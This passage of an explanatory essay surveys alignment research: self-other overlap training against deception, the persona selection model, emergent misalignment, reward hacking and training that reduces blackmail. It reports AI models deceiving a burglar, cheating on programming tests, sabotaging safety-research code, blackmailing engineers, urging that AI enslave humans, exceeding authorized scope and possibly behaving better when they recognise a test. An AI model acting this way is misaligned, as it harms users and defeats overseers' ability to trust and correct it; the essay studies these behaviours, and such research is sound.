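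Soares and Turner also disagreed about what the AI would want after thinking about its own values. Soares doubted that the strongest influence in training would be the one that survived, because a person may love mocking his opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. Turner answered that an AI still choosing mainly by how many diamonds each plan would produce wouldn't choose to become something that made none. One commenter thought that motives such as curiosity or the pursuit of power would have an advantage, because they are closely tied to the planning the AI uses to reflect. He treats his own urge to eat ice cream as a quirk to plan around, and an AI might come to see its interest in diamonds the same way.

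Nobody has carried out the plan. Another commenter suggested training a million AIs with slightly different rewards, checking how close each came to valuing diamonds, and doing the same with bananas and chairs. This would test whether people can choose in advance what a mind will value, which can't be learned from evolution's example. But he worried that the AIs that seemed best might just be the best liars, so researchers would also need a reliable way to read an AI's values from its network.

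### Representing others as oneself

The way people represent themselves overlaps with the way they represent others, and this overlap may help them feel empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried to give language models a similar overlap. They reasoned that to deceive someone, a model has to represent that person differently from itself.

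They used pairs of prompts that were alike except that one referred to the model and the other to somebody else. Each prompt produces a pattern of activity in a given layer of the network, which is a list of $n$ numbers. If the lists for the two prompts are $a$ and $b$, the training reduces

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2,$$

which is zero when the two patterns are identical. The researchers then told each model that a burglar wanted to steal something valuable. One room contained an expensive object and another a cheap one, and the model had to recommend a room to him. They counted it as deception if the model sent him to the cheap object.

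| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 2.7% |

The training had little effect on the models' general abilities. In a simple game, it also made agents trained by reward less deceptive.

The effects are large, but they may have little to do with empathy. A model asked which room it would choose to find something valuable names the room with the expensive object. If it now treats a question about the burglar like a question about itself, it will give the same answer, which happens to be the honest one. Most decent people would also lie to a burglar, so the test measures honesty in a case where honesty and kindness conflict.

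A capable assistant must also tell itself apart from others. For example, it has to know that it has read a document and the user hasn't. Further training on ordinary tasks would reward the assistant for making such distinctions, and might undo some of the overlap. Similarly, Byrnes expects that children would lose their empathy if innate circuits didn't keep rewarding it.

### Human characters learned from text

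Language models can learn much of how people behave without going through anything like a childhood. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, developers train a network to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Suppose that in a story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows.

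Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this is why AI assistants behave somewhat like people. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and robots. Later training, called *post-training*, selects one persona, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. On their view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

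Some of the evidence is behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. One of Anthropic's Claude models wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Studies of the networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. Patterns that are active when a network reads about sarcastic or secretive people also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers strengthen them.

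Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. The network might simulate the character faithfully, or it might have goals of its own and only play the character. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would have to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances over many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think that such results settle the question.

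If they are right, developers don't have to reproduce whatever makes people decent, because the network already contains decent characters to select. But it also contains many characters who are not decent, including HAL 9000 and fictional con men.

### How narrow training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily training can select the wrong character. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20% of its answers to a chosen set of questions, it gave dangerous advice or said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

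The effect mostly disappeared if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer suggested a malicious character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in the school play.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They saw a weaker effect in a model with only half a billion weights. Betley and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50% with newer models. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled the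 effect in GPT-4o. The same pattern was active in ordinary text during quotations from morally questionable characters.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that reward can produce the effect without anyone supplying examples of bad conduct. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people in other situations, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this other misconduct, although the model still cheated.

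A builder who cuts corners on a kitchen rarely becomes hostile to humanity as a result. He formed his other values before he started cutting corners, and his friends and family give him reasons to keep them. A model may instead infer from careless work what kind of character it is playing. If so, its values would be easier to form than a person's, but also easier to lose.

### How far good values spread

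Good behaviour learned in training can spread too, but the results vary. In Anthropic's tests, a model working for a fictional company finds that it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it misbehaved, on average, across the three tests.

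| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant does the right thing | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons well about its values | 3% |
| About three times as much of the same | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

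Training on examples of the right action helped much less than training on examples that also gave good reasons for it. Training the model on examples of giving users advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model never had to resist temptation itself in those examples. It also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

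Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

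Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported that documents about well-behaved AIs make a model behave better, and documents about badly behaved ones make it behave worse. OpenAI tested this on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and found a much smaller effect (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, March 2026). The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this step, called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and post-training. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly by reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

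Training on the good documents improved answers to multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. In ordinary conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The three copies were also about equal on average in tests of agents that carry out tasks. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, and that this may have mattered more than what the AIs in the documents chose to do.

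The two companies' results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's documents explained a character and its reasons, and later training reinforced that character, whereas OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios and no later training built on them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows why combining documents with later training might matter. Two models were given different documents about how they should behave, then trained on identical examples, and they learned different values. Good examples fit many possible values, as three Dalmatians fit many meanings of "fep", and the documents seem to affect which value a model infers.

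In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this training into an otherwise ordinary programme. Their model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning without this training. When they rewarded the traits only in conversations about health, behaviour also improved in other areas.

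Their model was also harder to corrupt. When they trained it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than that of a model with no prior reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether the good traits protected the model or whether any reinforcement learning would have.

Developers would like to know in advance which values will spread to which others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to see how each kind of training affected all 66. If a model sides with a value in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

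$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model chooses honesty 60% of the time. If training it to be kind raises this to 70%, the training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%, so $G$ is 0.25. If the rate instead falls to 45%, $G$ is −0.25.

How similar two values sound barely predicted whether training a model on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. When Liu and colleagues instead compared the models' internal activity as they acted on each value, the best methods reached 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for this kind of measure. They also cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A designer who chooses values by reading a list of them is therefore mostly guessing at their side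 effects, but can guess better by first examining the model's internal activity.

### Whether imitated decency survives reinforcement learning

Byrnes thinks that today's fairly decent language models are poor evidence about more powerful AI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that developers can easily get these models to behave helpfully and honestly because the models learn by imitation, in a way quite unlike anything people do. He expects future AI to get its behaviour from reinforcement learning instead, and to treat people as a resource to manipulate. In July 2026 he published an essay titled *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*.

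The two methods should fail differently. A system that learns by imitation can copy people's bad behaviour as well as their good behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed recognizably human failings in 2023, when it threatened users and declared its love for one of them. A reader of *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, which Byrnes published in August 2026, suggested that imitation might partly explain this. A system that learns from reward can find any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour no person would ever show, and the reward need not make it care about the people it affects. Developers use both methods on the same model, so it can fail in both ways.

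Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, also from July 2026, that LLMs' abilities still come mostly from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Part of his argument compares how much a model can learn from each method. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution to a programming problem and finds out only whether the solution passed. If it passes half the time, the result carries one bit of information. If it passes 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. When the model imitates a human solution of the same length, it can learn something from each of the 10,000 tokens. One reader concluded that reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use ways of reasoning it has already learned from people.

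This would explain why models have stayed human-like while developers have used more and more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues say their persona account didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In the OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code didn't make the models ruthless. Their scores on nearly all the tests in ordinary conversation improved as the training went on, even without safety training.

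MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is closer to what Byrnes fears, because the reward favoured cheating and the model's other behaviour got worse. So what the training rewards seems to matter at least as much as the amount of training. But developers can't always tell what they are rewarding, and a more capable model will find more ways to cheat that developers haven't noticed.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes says there is "no evidence either way" about systems so different from today's, in reply to an imagined optimist who complains that Byrnes has none. That is fair, but it also means that good behaviour from language models can't count against his view until he says how much reinforcement learning would be enough to test it. Marks and colleagues accept part of his worry. Networks trained from scratch can learn to play superhuman chess by reward alone, without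 any human character to draw on, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a persona. They expect that much more post-training would give it more opportunity to do so.

Byrnes would rather copy more of the process by giving an AI rewards like those behind human social drives. Rewards for passing tests or pleasing users leave out whatever makes people care about one another, but he doesn't yet know how to write better ones.

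Even if the persona survives, it may not be a good guide for a much more capable system. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but objects that training data contains no examples of superintelligent AI. A model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate from the characters it knew, and the result might not be what people would want. Developers can add stories about a kind superintelligence, but humans, or models of about human ability, would have to invent its behavior. History and fiction also contain many decent people whom power corrupted, so a system that predicts how its character would behave might predict the same for itself.

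These studies answer part of the question that evolution leaves open. Developers chose traits such as honesty in advance, and systems with roughly human abilities at many tasks then behaved more honestly in many situations they had not been trained for. The result is far from reliable, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had exceeded their authorized scope. The models in the training experiments were also mostly small or older, well behind the best systems of autumn 2026.

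Researchers also wrote the tests, or had other models write them, and people could judge the answers. A model may behave better because it recognizes a test, and OpenAI says its experiment didn't control for this. None of the studies gave a system real power over people who couldn't stop it. None took a model with good values and made it far more capable by reinforcement learning while keeping its training in values the same. That experiment would test the third premise most directly, and developers could start with models too weak to do much harm. But they would have to stop before the model became dangerous, so they would still be guessing how more capable models would behave.
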